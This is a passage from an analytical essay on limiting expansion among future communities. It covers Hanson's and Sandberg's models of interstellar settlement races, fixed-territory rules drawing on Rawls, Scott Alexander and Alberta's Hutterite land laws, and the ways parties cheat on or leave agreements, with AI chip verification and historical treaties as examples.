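The limit would also do little by itself about selection for expansion. A community that started with 1% of total use and grew one percentage point a year faster than the rest would account for about 36% after 400 years, compared with half if growth continued for another 60 years until resources ran out. The approaching limit would give the parties a reason to hurry unless they had divided the permitted eighth in advance.

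### Hanson's model of a race between the stars

Elvis and Milligan worried about resources running out. In a race for new territory, settlers may also burn resources just to arrive sooner. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models such a race, partly to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. In the model, a probe lands at a star system and starts a colony, which grows for a while and then sends out more probes. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so the first probe to arrive gets the system. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that colonies differ in their values and can act independently.

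The colonists choose how long to stay, how far to send their probes, how fast the probes fly and how much shielding they carry. The expected number of probes that survive the journey from one colony is:

G = R(s) / (C × A)

R(s) is the amount of resources the colony has after growing for s years, minus the fixed cost of building a launch site. C is the cost of launching one probe, which rises with speed and shielding. A is the number that must leave for one to survive. The speed of the frontier depends on the stops as well as the flights. If probes travel a distance x at speed v, it is:

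frontier speed = x / (s + x/v)

Suppose a colony's resources double every ten years, and its probes fly 20 light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 40 years. A patient colony waits 100 years and sends enough probes for eight to survive. A hasty one waits 70 years and can build an eighth as many, so one survives. The hasty colony's descendants advance 20 light-years every 110 years, while the patient colony's descendants take 140 years to cover the same distance. After 10,000 years the hasty line is about 390 light-years ahead. The patient line has more descendants in each generation at first, but the hasty line has already claimed the systems at the frontier by the time they arrive.

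The same reasoning applies to any frontier colony that produces more than one surviving probe. It could launch earlier or send its probes further and still replace itself, and its descendants would pull ahead. Selection favours faster expansion until G falls to 1, when each colony has grown enormously but on average only one of its probes survives.

Colonists would also spend heavily on shielding. If the risk of destruction is constant along the route, a trillion ordinary probes are worth no more than a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. A colony that spent part of its wealth on comfort or art would have less left for probes, so it would have to launch them later or send fewer.

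Colonists who fall behind by accident still have their ancestors' preferences, so they chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations where they are. They ignore projects that pay off too slowly, such as collecting most of a star's light. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The race would therefore waste the resources that are quickest to exploit, but large amounts of matter and energy would remain.

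Hanson acknowledged that a second wave of slower settlers with different preferences could follow the first and use what it left, and he named this as one of the most serious gaps in his analysis. In March 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested another possible gap, that the pressure for speed might affect only the borders of a settled region, not its interior. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to model this to be sure.

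The model also suggests that an agreement to slow down would have to come early, while most settlers might still gladly avoid the waste. After many generations of selection, those at the frontier would value staying ahead for its own sake, much as Carlsmith's locust-like communities do, and would have no reason to sign. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) wrote that how our descendants behave at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

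### When the richer side takes everything

Hanson's result depends on many short journeys, which give selection time to work. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considered much longer ones. He and a colleague had calculated that a civilisation could use a small part of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Selection has less opportunity to change the settlers' values when there are so few generations between the first launch and the last settlement.

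Sandberg then worked out how much speed a civilisation could buy. Suppose it turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with perfect efficiency. The probes' speed is:

v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. If half the mass goes into probes, they travel at 87% of the speed of light. If only a tenth does, they reach 99.5%. The civilisation has then given up four fifths of its probes for about 15% more speed.

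Probes also need fuel to brake. Even with an ideal rocket, a probe arriving at 87% of the speed of light must set out with 3.7 times the mass of its payload, and one arriving at 99.5% needs about 20 times. Fast probes also collide with dust, and interstellar gas acts on them like a beam of radiation. Heavier shielding helps, but at some point extra resources add almost no speed.

Before the racers reach that point, a small advantage can let one group claim every destination. Suppose two groups start from the same place at the same time with mature technology, and each can see what the other is doing. The richer group can send equally heavy probes to all the same destinations and use its extra energy to make them faster, so it arrives first everywhere. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize a settled system, because the owners could destroy its resources before losing them. The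 poorer group therefore gets nothing, even if it started with 49% of the resources. Because a modest difference in wealth could become a permanent monopoly, equal growth before departure matters much more than the growth formula implies.

Sandberg describes several ways the poorer group might escape this result:

- It can concentrate on a few targets and reach them with faster probes, if it keeps its choice secret. A rival that found out could do the same and still win.
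- It can launch early and in secret while the richer group waits for better technology.
- It can gather resources nearby before setting out for distant systems. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources takes 240 years to reach a target 200 light-years away. A weaker group would need 361 years if it went directly, but by harvesting nearby systems first it can arrive after 214.
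- It can gamble once both sides have reached the maximum practical speed, because luck then helps to decide which probe arrives first.

The third method works only if the richer group makes a mistake, since it could claim the nearby systems first. The fourth gives both groups a reason to launch large numbers of unreliable probes in the hope that a few succeed.

### Speed limits for probes

If the settlers agreed on a maximum speed, none of them could gain by burning more fuel to overtake the others. They would reach less territory at lower speeds, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. The table shows the results of Sandberg's formulas for four possible limits, assuming that probes stop regularly to regain the speed they lose to cosmic expansion.

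| Maximum speed (share of light speed) | Energy of motion per kg of probe (1 = all the energy in 1 kg of matter) | Volume within reach (share of the volume reachable at light speed) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 13% |
| 80% | 0.67 | 51% |
| 99% | 6.1 | 97% |
| 99.9% | 21 | 99.7% |

Under a limit of 50% of the speed of light, most of the reachable universe would be lost. Under a limit of 99%, only 3% would be lost, and a probe travelling at 99.9% would need about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram as one at 99%. Communities that want resources as a means to something else might easily accept a limit near the top of this range. Within a single galaxy, cosmic expansion has almost no effect, so even a low limit would only delay settlement.

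However, restricting flight speed would not fully control how fast the frontier advances. In the example from Hanson's model, the hasty colony's probes fly no faster than the patient colony's, but its frontier advances 27% faster because they make shorter stops. The settlers would have to limit average speed over the whole journey, including stops, and check compliance in systems many light-years apart.

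A speed limit could also start the race sooner. Without one, waiting for better technology often makes sense, because a faster probe can overtake an earlier one. Sandberg calculated that over a billion light-years, a speed increase of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. If every probe has the same top speed, the first to leave will normally arrive first, so each community will launch as soon as its technology reaches the limit. A common launch date would prevent this, but communities could still compete by sending more probes. Settling ownership in advance would remove most of the reasons to race, and the speed limit would then mainly guard against people who ignored the division.

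### How much an unregulated race would waste

Sandberg concluded that his results did not support the view that settlement must waste significant resources, although Hanson's wildfire comparison suggests large losses. The volume a civilisation has to harvest to reach top speed is tiny compared with the volume it can then settle. A community that wants to build happy societies could travel as fast as a locust-like one, settle first and build afterwards. If keeping up used 1% of each star system, the community would still have 99% left.

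Sandberg still saw risks in leaving settlement unregulated. Settlers who are far enough apart can no longer enforce agreements, so any bad rules they start with may become permanent. They might also use resources too soon. The same energy can support far more computation in the distant future, when the universe will be much colder, and Sandberg cited an estimate that using it too early could reduce its value by a factor of 10³⁰. If conflict or insecure ownership led people to use their energy immediately, the loss could be much larger than the resources used for the journeys.

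A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave an 80% chance that space would have defence dominance, meaning that holding a territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. On that view, letting locust-like communities compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The commenter still wanted serious precautions wherever defence dominance was absent or uncertain. Carlsmith had said in the talk that people often told him they were confident about defence dominance in space, and that their certainty surprised him.

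The 20% figure is based on the assumption that almost all of the future is safe if defence is easy and almost all of it is lost otherwise. But defence dominance protects only systems that already have owners. If locust-like communities could travel even slightly faster than others, they might reach most of the empty systems first, and defence dominance would then help them keep those systems. The optimistic estimate therefore also requires that everyone can reach nearly the same top speed without using up much of what they hoped to gain. Sandberg's calculations make this plausible for journeys between galaxies, but they give less support for it on short trips between stars, where the length of each stop matters as much as the speed of the probe.

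The same commenter argued that a race to launch, besides disadvantaging communities that pause to reflect, leaves less time to set up protection against dangers that a single settler could create. The commenter's example was vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Settlers who launched a century later would lose very little territory to cosmic expansion, but in an open race rivals could take everything before they arrived.

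## Binding communities to fixed territories

A limit on territory lets a community grow in members and wealth, provided it acquires no more land. To enforce it, officials need to know only where the borders are and who holds the land on each side, whereas a population quota requires them to count children or digital copies.

### Who pays for growth

Suppose 100 communities each have 1,000 people and 1,000 units of resources, and one of them doubles its population. The table compares the results when everyone draws equally on a common stock and when each community lives on its own territory.

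| Arrangement | Units per head in the growing community | Units per head elsewhere | Growing community's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Common stock | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1,980 |
| Fixed territories | 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 |

With a common stock, the growing community nearly doubles its total resources, while each member's share falls by only 1%. The extra 980 units come from its neighbours. With fixed territories, resources per head in the growing community fall by half and the neighbours lose nothing. Economists call this internalising a cost, because the people who cause the cost also bear it.

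When a community grows within fixed borders, its income per head may fall by less than its resources per head. In a standard economic model where land accounts for a third of output, doubling the workforce on the same land raises total output by 59% and lowers output per head by 21%. The members are poorer, but the community as a whole can spend more on weapons, lobbying and anything else where total wealth matters. Fixed borders therefore protect the neighbours' land but do not prevent one community from becoming more powerful than another.

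### Rawls on territory and population

In *The Law of Peoples*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) included a rule of this kind in his account of international justice. He imagined representatives of peoples choosing principles for their dealings with one another, without knowing the size of their own people's economy. He thought they would agree to respect one another's independence, keep treaties and go to war only in self-defence.

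Rawls compared a people's territory to property. He argued that an asset tends to deteriorate unless a definite owner has to maintain it and bears the loss for failing to do so. The territory must support its people for ever, so they are responsible for both the condition of the land and the size of the population. If they neglect either, they may not make up for it by conquering their neighbours or by migrating into another people's territory without that people's consent. Rawls accepted that borders may be historical accidents, but he thought that without a world government there had to be borders of some kind. He followed Kant in expecting a world government to become either a despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars.

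Rawls gave two examples of how this responsibility works. In the first, two countries start with equal wealth and population. One industrialises and saves more, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich. In the second example, both countries start with high population growth and give women equal rights. Women in one country flourish in politics and business, and its population gradually stops growing. In the other, women freely hold religious and social values that keep growth high. Again the first country ends up twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong in either case to tax the richer country to benefit the poorer one.

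Rawls believed that peoples with good institutions must help societies that are too burdened to establish their own, but that this duty ends once they have done so. After that, he thought, the wealth gap doesn't matter in itself. But his examples stop after a few decades. With a growth gap of one percentage point, the richer country in the first example would be twice as rich as the other after about 70 years and 100 times as rich after 460. Rawls relied on liberal and decent peoples having no wish to attack one another. If that assumption failed, a country 100 times as rich as its neighbour could ignore the border between them.

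Rawls also expected population pressure to ease wherever women gained equal rights. He cited the Indian state of Kerala, where births per woman fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991 without coercion, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0. His second example weakens this expectation, because women in the fast-growing country already have equal rights and its population still keeps growing.

### Children and their parents' choices

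Children in the fast-growing country inherit less than children across the border, though they did not choose its birth rate. Cosmopolitans object to this because they hold that justice applies to individuals wherever they live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* describes one version of their view, in which citizenship is a hierarchy no easier to justify than those of class and gender.

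Thomas Pogge points out in *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* that in Rawls's theory of justice within a single country, every person has a representative in the imagined negotiations. In the international version, only whole peoples have representatives, so nobody represents the children of a people that chose badly. Allen Buchanan (2000) argued in *Rawls's Law of Peoples* that Rawls also overlooked the global basic structure, the worldwide institutions that affect how each society fares. If trade rules keep a country poor, its poverty is not simply the result of its own choices.

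Samuel Freeman, quoted in *Is territorial possession a form of property?*, defended Rawls by arguing that control of territory is not an institution, since peoples have often held land without anyone else's recognition. That defence would not cover borders set by an initial allocation, because a common authority would have drawn them and could have drawn them differently.

Sharing everything equally would move the burden to other children. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 people and 1,000 units of resources, and one doubles its population. Equal division would give everyone two thirds of a unit, so children in the other country would lose a third of their resources because of choices that parents in the growing one made. A guaranteed minimum of 0.6 units per person would take less from the other country, 200 of its 1,000 units. But if the growing country doubled its population again,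 the guarantee could not be met even if the other country gave up everything, because 2,000 units among 5,000 people is 0.4 each. A guarantee for children therefore eventually needs a limit on population, as Shulman and Bostrom concluded about a safety net for digital minds.

### Alexander's Archipelago

Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2040*, described a looser arrangement in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his story, a wizard reveals an undiscovered archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Religious conservatives, social justice activists, libertarians and dieters all set up communities with their own rules. A central government called UniGov stops them from invading one another or causing harm across borders, for instance through carbon emissions. It also lets each community keep out broadcasts and goods it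 doesn't want. Every child takes a class about the other communities. Anyone who wants to leave gets free transport, and UniGov uses force against any community that tries to stop them.

The essay gives no rule for a community that outgrows its island. People with enough supporters can get a ship and settle uninhabited land, so the question doesn't arise while there is spare land. But if an island filled up every 25 years and sent half its people to a new one, and each new island did the same, one way of life would have spread to 1,024 islands after 250 years, even though no island had expanded. Alexander acknowledges that the real world lacks the archipelago's vast frontier.

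Once every island had an owner, the ban on war would confine each community to its own land, and its own members would suffer the effects of crowding. However, in a passage about racial separatism, Alexander suggests taxing wealthier communities to support poorer ones. Without further conditions, an island that had become poor through rapid growth would qualify for this support, and its neighbours would again pay for part of that growth.

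### The right to leave and the right to refuse

People can use a right to leave only if somewhere will take them. But if every community must admit everyone who arrives, a fast-growing neighbour can send its surplus people across the border, and the limit on territory protects nobody. Rawls gave peoples at least a qualified right to restrict immigration but did not say what the qualifications were. He saw persecution, oppression, famine and population pressure as major causes of migration, and expected them to disappear among peoples with good institutions.

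Alexander lets communities turn people away but requires UniGov's capital to accept anyone. Nobody is trapped, but the capital absorbs other communities' growth. Suppose an island of a million people doubles every generation and sends half its members to the capital each time. After ten generations, the island still has a million people and the same resources per head, while the capital has taken in ten million people and must also accommodate their descendants.

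The designers could require a community to transfer resources along with the people it sends away. In the earlier example, the growing community has half a unit per head and its neighbours have one. If 100 of its members moved to a neighbouring community of 1,000, resources per head there would fall to 0.91, or only to 0.95 if each brought half a unit from home. The home community would also gain nothing per head by sending people away. The community would have to provide these resources, because charging the emigrants would make it harder to leave.

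Alexander discusses a related problem, in which parents use a high-tax community's schools and then move somewhere cheaper. He suggests they might keep paying higher taxes after they leave. The money could go to UniGov, so someone who had fled oppression wouldn't have to support the community she had escaped.

He also doubts that many people would move. Americans can choose among 50 states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet they seldom move for political reasons, because jobs, property, friends and family keep them where they are. Emigration may therefore slow a fast-growing community less than one would expect from a formal right to leave.

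### Growing without new land

A border determines who governs a piece of land, but outsiders may still own it. A community confined to its territory could buy farms, mines and companies in neighbouring ones and live partly on the profits. If the rule also forbids such purchases, officials have to watch for disguised sales, as they would under a ban on selling shares.

Client communities are harder to forbid. The United States invaded Afghanistan and Iraq and replaced their governments but annexed nothing, and the political scientist Tanisha Fazal observes in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that the maps largely stayed the same. A rich community might gain similar influence without an invasion by lending money to a neighbour, funding one of its political parties or helping sympathisers found a new community next door.

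Communities could also gain influence through the voting rules of any common government. Voting by headcount rewards crowding just as it rewards copying. If each territory has one vote instead, a community can gain nine more votes by dividing its territory into ten.

Fixed borders also do not affect selection inside each territory. If a community of 1,000 shares its resources equally, one extra child reduces everyone's share by about 0.1%, so nearly all of the loss falls on other families. A small group that keeps growing faster than the rest will eventually become the majority. It could then take over the government and change the territory's policy towards neighbouring territories. Dividing the land among households, as Plato proposed, would make each family bear more of the loss from its own extra children, but only with his strict controls on sale and inheritance.

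### Alberta's limits on Hutterite colonies

From 1942 to the early 1970s, the Canadian province of Alberta tried to contain the fast-growing Hutterites by restricting their land. The Hutterites are pacifist Christians who own property in common and live in farming colonies of roughly 100 people. About 440 of them settled communally in what is now South Dakota in the 1870s, and by 1990 there were about 31,500, an average growth of 3.7% a year. Couples typically had around nine children, few members left and few outsiders joined. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* explains that a colony prepares to divide as it nears 150 people, and about half its members move to new land.

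Hutterites began moving to Alberta in about 1918, after facing hostility in the United States for refusing military service. During the Second World War, high food prices gave them money to buy more land in the south of the province, and other residents accused them of land grabbing. Time's *Homes for Hutterites* reported almost 4,000 Hutterites in 33 colonies when the wartime restrictions were about to end.

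Those restrictions began in 1942, when Alberta banned the sale of land to "any enemy alien or Hutterite" (Epp Buckingham, *Invited but not welcomed*, 2015). The federal government disallowed the law over its mention of enemy aliens. The province replaced it with *The Land Sales Prohibition Act* (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 1944), which omitted those words but still barred Hutterites from buying land or taking new leases. Offenders faced a fine of up to $2,000 or a year in prison.

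After the war the province introduced lasting limits through the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *The Communal Property Act* (1947). Under the bill, existing colonies could hold no more land than they had on 1 March 1944. A new colony had to be at least 40 miles from any existing colony's land and could own at most 6,400 acres, or ten square miles. No more than half of the land it bought could already be cultivated, and sellers had to offer the land to war veterans first. At the minimum distance, the whole province, including its mountains and forests, would have had room for roughly 200 new colonies, on less than 1% of the land. From 1950 each new colony also needed the cabinet's approval.

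Supporters of the limits said ordinary farmers could not compete with the colonies. According to historyofrights.ca's *Hutterites*, they blamed the colonies' tax status and supposedly low standard of living, and accused Hutterites of refusing to assimilate and contributing little to rural communities. Gordon Taylor was still making this case as a member of the Legislative Assembly of Alberta in its debate of 16 November 1972. He said a normal farmer couldn't tell his wife to live without a car or a radio and make do with one black dress a year. In his view, the colonies were winning land because their members consumed so little, a complaint about expansionist selection.

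The colonies responded by spreading out. They had been concentrated in southern Alberta, but by the 1970s there was one as far north as Peace River, according to *Hutterite Immigration*. The Encyclopedia of Saskatchewan records that the province had no colonies before 1949 and has gained more than fifty since. Epp Buckingham reports that Hutterites also found ways to evade the law when they couldn't get enough land. They challenged it in court, but in 1949 a judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction to decide whether it was constitutional.

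Alberta had 80 colonies by June 1972, when the lawyer P. G. Davies (1972) represented them in *Brief Submitted To Provincial Legislative Committee Re Communal Land Use*. The number had risen from 33 in about 25 years, or 3.5% a year, which is close to the Hutterites' long-run rate of population growth. It might have risen faster without the law, since some groups probably settled in Saskatchewan instead.

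The acreage limit seems to have had little effect on the size of colonies. By 1972 Alberta allowed each colony about 12 to 24 square miles, depending on the soil, and the average colony had about 16. A member of the legislative committee that reviewed the law told the Legislative Assembly that colonies in Montana, which had no restrictions, were about the same size. Hutterites grow by founding new colonies, so a cap on each colony's land did not limit the total land they held. Taylor proposed limiting the total by restricting communal farms to three or four per cent of the arable land in each municipality.

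A second legal challenge, *Walter v. Attorney General of Alberta*, reached the Supreme Court of Canada. The Hutterites argued that the Act was really about religion, on which only the federal Parliament could legislate. They also said it discriminated against them, broke promises the federal government had made when they immigrated, and violated the 1960 Canadian Bill of Rights. The court unanimously upheld the Act in 1969. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Communal Properties Act Case*, it reasoned that the law concerned land ownership in Alberta and so fell within the province's powers. In a passage quoted in Alexi's *The definition of religion in Canada*, Justice Ronald Martland defined religion as matters of faith and worship. This excluded communal ownership, which Hutterites consider essential to their faith.

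The limits ended through politics instead. Alberta adopted a Bill of Rights in 1972, and the committee concluded that the Communal Property Act would conflict with it. The legislature could have kept the Act by declaring that it applied notwithstanding the Bill of Rights, but repealed it. Taylor objected that 84% of the people who signed submissions to the committee had wanted some control. The committee recommended voluntary guidelines, including a distance of 15 miles between colonies, and the province set up a liaison office to work with Hutterite elders.

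Hutterites' share of the rural population grew partly because other people were leaving. The Western Producer's *Hutterites* notes that farm numbers and rural population in western Canada had fallen fairly steadily since the 1930s while the colonies multiplied. Colony growth later slowed as birth rates declined, without any legal cap. Across North America, the number of colonies rose from 483 in 2009 to 544 in 2024, or about 0.8% a year.

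### How far states have stopped taking land

Alberta could enforce its limits through land registries and courts. Borders between states depend more on the territorial integrity norm, which forbids changing them by force. It has roots in nineteenth-century Latin America, where newly independent states adopted the old colonial boundaries, but it has had most of its influence since 1945.

Earlier researchers credited the norm with a sharp fall in conquest after 1945 and its virtual disappearance after 1975. The political scientist Dan Altman (2020) used more complete data in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* and found that attempts to conquer whole states did become rare, but attempts to seize parts of them remained much more common than scholars had recognised. Before 1945, governments often started a war and then occupied large areas. Since then they have more often taken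 a small area and tried to avoid a war over it.

Many of these areas have little economic or ethnic value. Altman and Lee argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (2022) that people often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that ambitious military officers may gain from doing so. If they are right, giving every community enough land would not remove the temptation to take more.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 departed from the post-war pattern because it aimed to capture an entire country. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that other powers may be tempted to do the same if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, especially if other countries recognise the transfer.

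Small seizures could also add up over the long periods that proposals for space must cover, even if defence dominance made it impractical to conquer a whole territory. A community that lost 0.1% of its remaining land every year would still have 90% after a century, but only 37% after a thousand years.

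## Why a party would break the limits

A community that keeps to a limit relies on the others to do the same. Even a small breach can matter, because a party that exceeds the limit gains on everyone who obeys it, and the gains compound. A stricter limit also makes a breach more tempting. If communities could grow by 60% a year without a limit and the limit is 10%, a party that ignores it can grow 50 percentage points a year faster than the rest. If the limit is 5%, the difference is 55 points.

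A party can escape a limit in four ways:

- Secret cheating: it claims to comply while growing faster in hiding.
- Open withdrawal: it announces that it will no longer comply.
- Growth from outside: it never signed the agreement and expands while the signatories hold back.
- Renegotiation: it has outgrown its share and uses its new strength to demand a larger one.

### How long a cheat needs to catch up

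Suppose a cheat starts at 1/R of everyone else's combined size and grows faster than they do by Δg, with continuous compounding. It draws level after:

t = ln(R) / Δg

*AI 2040* estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers know who their customers are. If one party secretly kept the other 1.5%, everyone else would have about 66 times as many chips. The natural logarithm of 66 is about 4.2, so if the hidden stock grew 50 percentage points a year faster than the declared one, it would catch up in 4.2 / 0.5, or about eight years.

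| Hidden share of the total | Years to draw level, gap of 10 points | Gap of 50 points | Gap of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 1.5% | 42 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 14 | 6.9 |

Better inspection adds less time than one might expect. With a gap of 50 points, cutting the hidden share from 1.5% to 0.1% adds about five years, while halving the gap doubles the time.

The gap between growth rates must be measured in continuous rates. The American and Chinese growth rates in the earlier example, 150% and 100% a year, differ by 50 points as annual rates but only 22 points as continuous rates. A cheat with that 22-point advantage and 1.5% of the total would need about 19 years to reach half.

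A party that has to hide may not manage even that. Under the *AI 2040* agreement, inspectors also watch the factories that make new chips, so a secret project can't easily add to its stock. The forecasters assume the project has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with the equivalent of about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The danger is that the project trains AI that the agreement forbids, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasters estimate it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

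### Punishing a cheat in time

An agreement is self-enforcing if every party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, even with no higher authority to compel them. The others must therefore be able to discover a breach and respond before the cheat is too strong to punish. If it becomes too strong when it reaches a fraction p of their combined size, the condition is:

time to detect + time to respond < ln(pR) / Δg

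In the example, the others have about eight years to respond if the cheat must match their size to be safe. They have less than six if it needs only a quarter of their size, which might be enough if it can concentrate its forces while theirs are scattered.

Technology can make secret projects both easier and harder to detect. *AI 2040* predicts that lie detectors and better monitoring will expose any secret project by 2040. But chips and training methods are also improving, so a project that now needs a data centre the size of a city might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory. Inspectors would then have to search for a few scattered computers.

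A breach may also look innocent until it is well advanced, because no single step, such as one new factory, would justify a confrontation. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* imagines a state that already has mines and factories in space and expands them slowly and stealthily until it reaches a critical mass.

Being larger does not always protect a party that cheats. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to civilisations in different star systems. A one-tonne object travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of the world's nuclear weapons, so a small party might be able to do unacceptable damage to a much larger one. Korhonen mentions an estimate that the ability to destroy any ten cities would be enough to deter the United States or Russia. However,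 a threat to destroy cities is more believable as a response to an attack than to growth one percentage point above the limit.

Someone must also be willing to punish a breach. Forethought points out that punishing an aggressor leaves the punisher worse off, and that parties in nearby galaxies would prefer to stay out of the conflict and strengthen their own defences. If every neighbour does this, a breach can go unpunished even when the others could easily have stopped it together.

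### How distance delays punishment

News from a colony d light-years away takes at least d years to arrive, and a response takes at least as long again. Even if observers recognise the breach at once and their ships travel at the speed of light, they can punish the cheat in time only if:

2d < ln(pR) / Δg

If a colony starts at 1.5% of the total and is safe once it draws level, a gap of 50 points means it must be less than 4.2 light-years away for punishment to work. That is slightly closer than the nearest star. A gap of one point raises the limit to about 210 light-years. For punishment to work across the 100,000 light-years of the Milky Way, the gap would have to be below about 0.002 points.

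These figures hold only if the cheat's growth can keep compounding. A colony confined to one star system would soon run out of matter and energy, so a cheat is dangerous mainly if it can also spread to other systems.

Several writers think distance rules out central control. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that an interstellar Napoleon could not rule colonies farther away than light can travel in a lifetime. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* makes a similar point with the example of police who arrive three weeks after a robbery. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allows states to visit one another's installations after giving notice, but Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, doubts that a state could send a representative to inspect equipment in another star system.

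Korhonen's argument suggests that slow punishment can still deter. Since weapons would take decades or centuries to arrive anyway, the victims of an attack would only need to be sure that some of their weapons would survive for retaliation, and would not need to keep them ready for immediate launch.

But a potential cheat must also care about punishment that far ahead to be deterred by it. Suppose each party gets 3 units of benefit a year while everyone complies. A cheat gets 5 a year until the others respond and 1 a year after that. If it discounts the future at 2% a year, it gains by cheating whenever the response takes more than about 34 years, which is the time light takes to reach a colony 17 light-years away and return. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the response could take almost 700 years and still deter cheating. Patience therefore helps distant agreements last, but patient communities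 also save more and outgrow their neighbours.

Defence dominance helps protect law-abiding communities from a colony that has broken its growth cap. But that colony benefits from the same protection, so the others have little power to reverse what it has done.

### Open withdrawal

A state can escape a treaty openly. Haqq-Misra notes that a state bound by a treaty can adhere to it, withdraw from it or ignore it, and that other states find it hard to compel one that rejects international courts. Japan gave notice when it left the naval treaty. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran less than three years after joining it. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026.

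Given this record, *AI 2040* aims for its agreement to serve its purpose within a decade or two. A permanent limit on expansion would have to last far longer. If an agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has an 82% chance of lasting ten years, a 13% chance of lasting a century and about two chances in a billion of lasting a thousand years.

A collapse is more dangerous if the parties have built up capacity that they are not allowed to use. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that the *AI 2040* agreement would pile up "dry tinder", a large stock of computing power that its owners could quickly redirect to forbidden research. A party might then leave when it expected to gain most from a head start.

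The scenario's answer is to make progress reversible. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a rule that if the agreement broke down, any computing power built since it began would be destroyed, possibly through kill switches controlled by the rival. This greatly reduces the reward for leaving, but it also gives each country a way to cripple the other's economy, which it might threaten to do in an unrelated quarrel. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests limiting the amount of computing power from the start, so that less is available if the agreement breaks down. Everyone would grow more slowly while the agreement lasts.

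### The Treaty of Tordesillas

In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided the lands their explorers were reaching, most of which already had inhabitants. The Treaty of Tordesillas drew a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain could claim new lands to the west and Portugal those to the east.

The division worked fairly well between the two signatories. When they disagreed about where the line ran on the other side of the world, Spain sold Portugal its claim to the Moluccas, the source of cloves, for 350,000 ducats in 1529. Portuguese settlers pushed far past the line in South America, but the two governments also settled that dispute by treaty, in 1750.

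In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, Spain and Portugal agreed to divide newly discovered lands outside Europe along a line in the Atlantic. No other ruler had agreed to the line. Henry VII of England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic, and Cabot reached North America in 1497. Francis I of France is said to have asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. The Dutch took Portuguese posts in the Moluccas in 1605 and later held part of Brazil for more than twenty years. In 1670 Spain formally recognised England's possessions in the Americas.

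Spain and Portugal offered the other kingdoms nothing in return for staying away and did not have the ships to keep them out. Their agreement may even have left the other kingdoms more to take, since neither country was supposed to settle the other's half.

Agreements about space could face the same problem. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and called for equitable sharing, but Haqq-Misra reports that no state able to launch spacecraft has ratified it. His working hypothesis is that at least one spacefaring state will reject any compulsory sharing of space resources. *AI 2040* tries to bring outsiders in by offering them data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces. This might satisfy existing governments, but communities that don't exist yet can't agree to it. Colonists' descendants and newly created digital minds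 might reject the original limits, much as Francis rejected the line.

### Lebanon's National Pact

Parties that accept a division may demand a new one after their relative sizes change. Lebanon's 1932 census counted 861,399 people, including emigrants, and found more Christians than Muslims. In 1943, as the country was gaining independence from France, Maronite Christian and Sunni Muslim leaders reached an unwritten agreement, the National Pact. Christians would not seek French protection, and Muslims would give up the idea of union with Syria. The pact also confirmed the practice of sharing high offices among the religious communities. Christians held six seats in parliament for every five held by Muslims.

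Country Studies' *The National Pact* describes the arrangement as an interim measure, but it lasted more than four decades. The Muslim population, especially the Shiites, grew faster than the Christian one. If the smaller group grows one percentage point a year faster, it erases a six-to-five lead in 18 years. Nobody could say exactly when Muslims drew level in Lebanon, because the government avoided a new census. According to Country Studies, Christians, particularly Maronites, feared that a Muslim majority would strip them of their privileges.

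Civil war broke out in 1975. In 1989 Lebanese members of parliament met in the Saudi city of Taif and agreed to divide the seats equally between Christians and Muslims. They raised the number of seats from 99 to 108 and shifted power from the Maronite president to the prime minister, who is always a Sunni. The fighting ended the following year.

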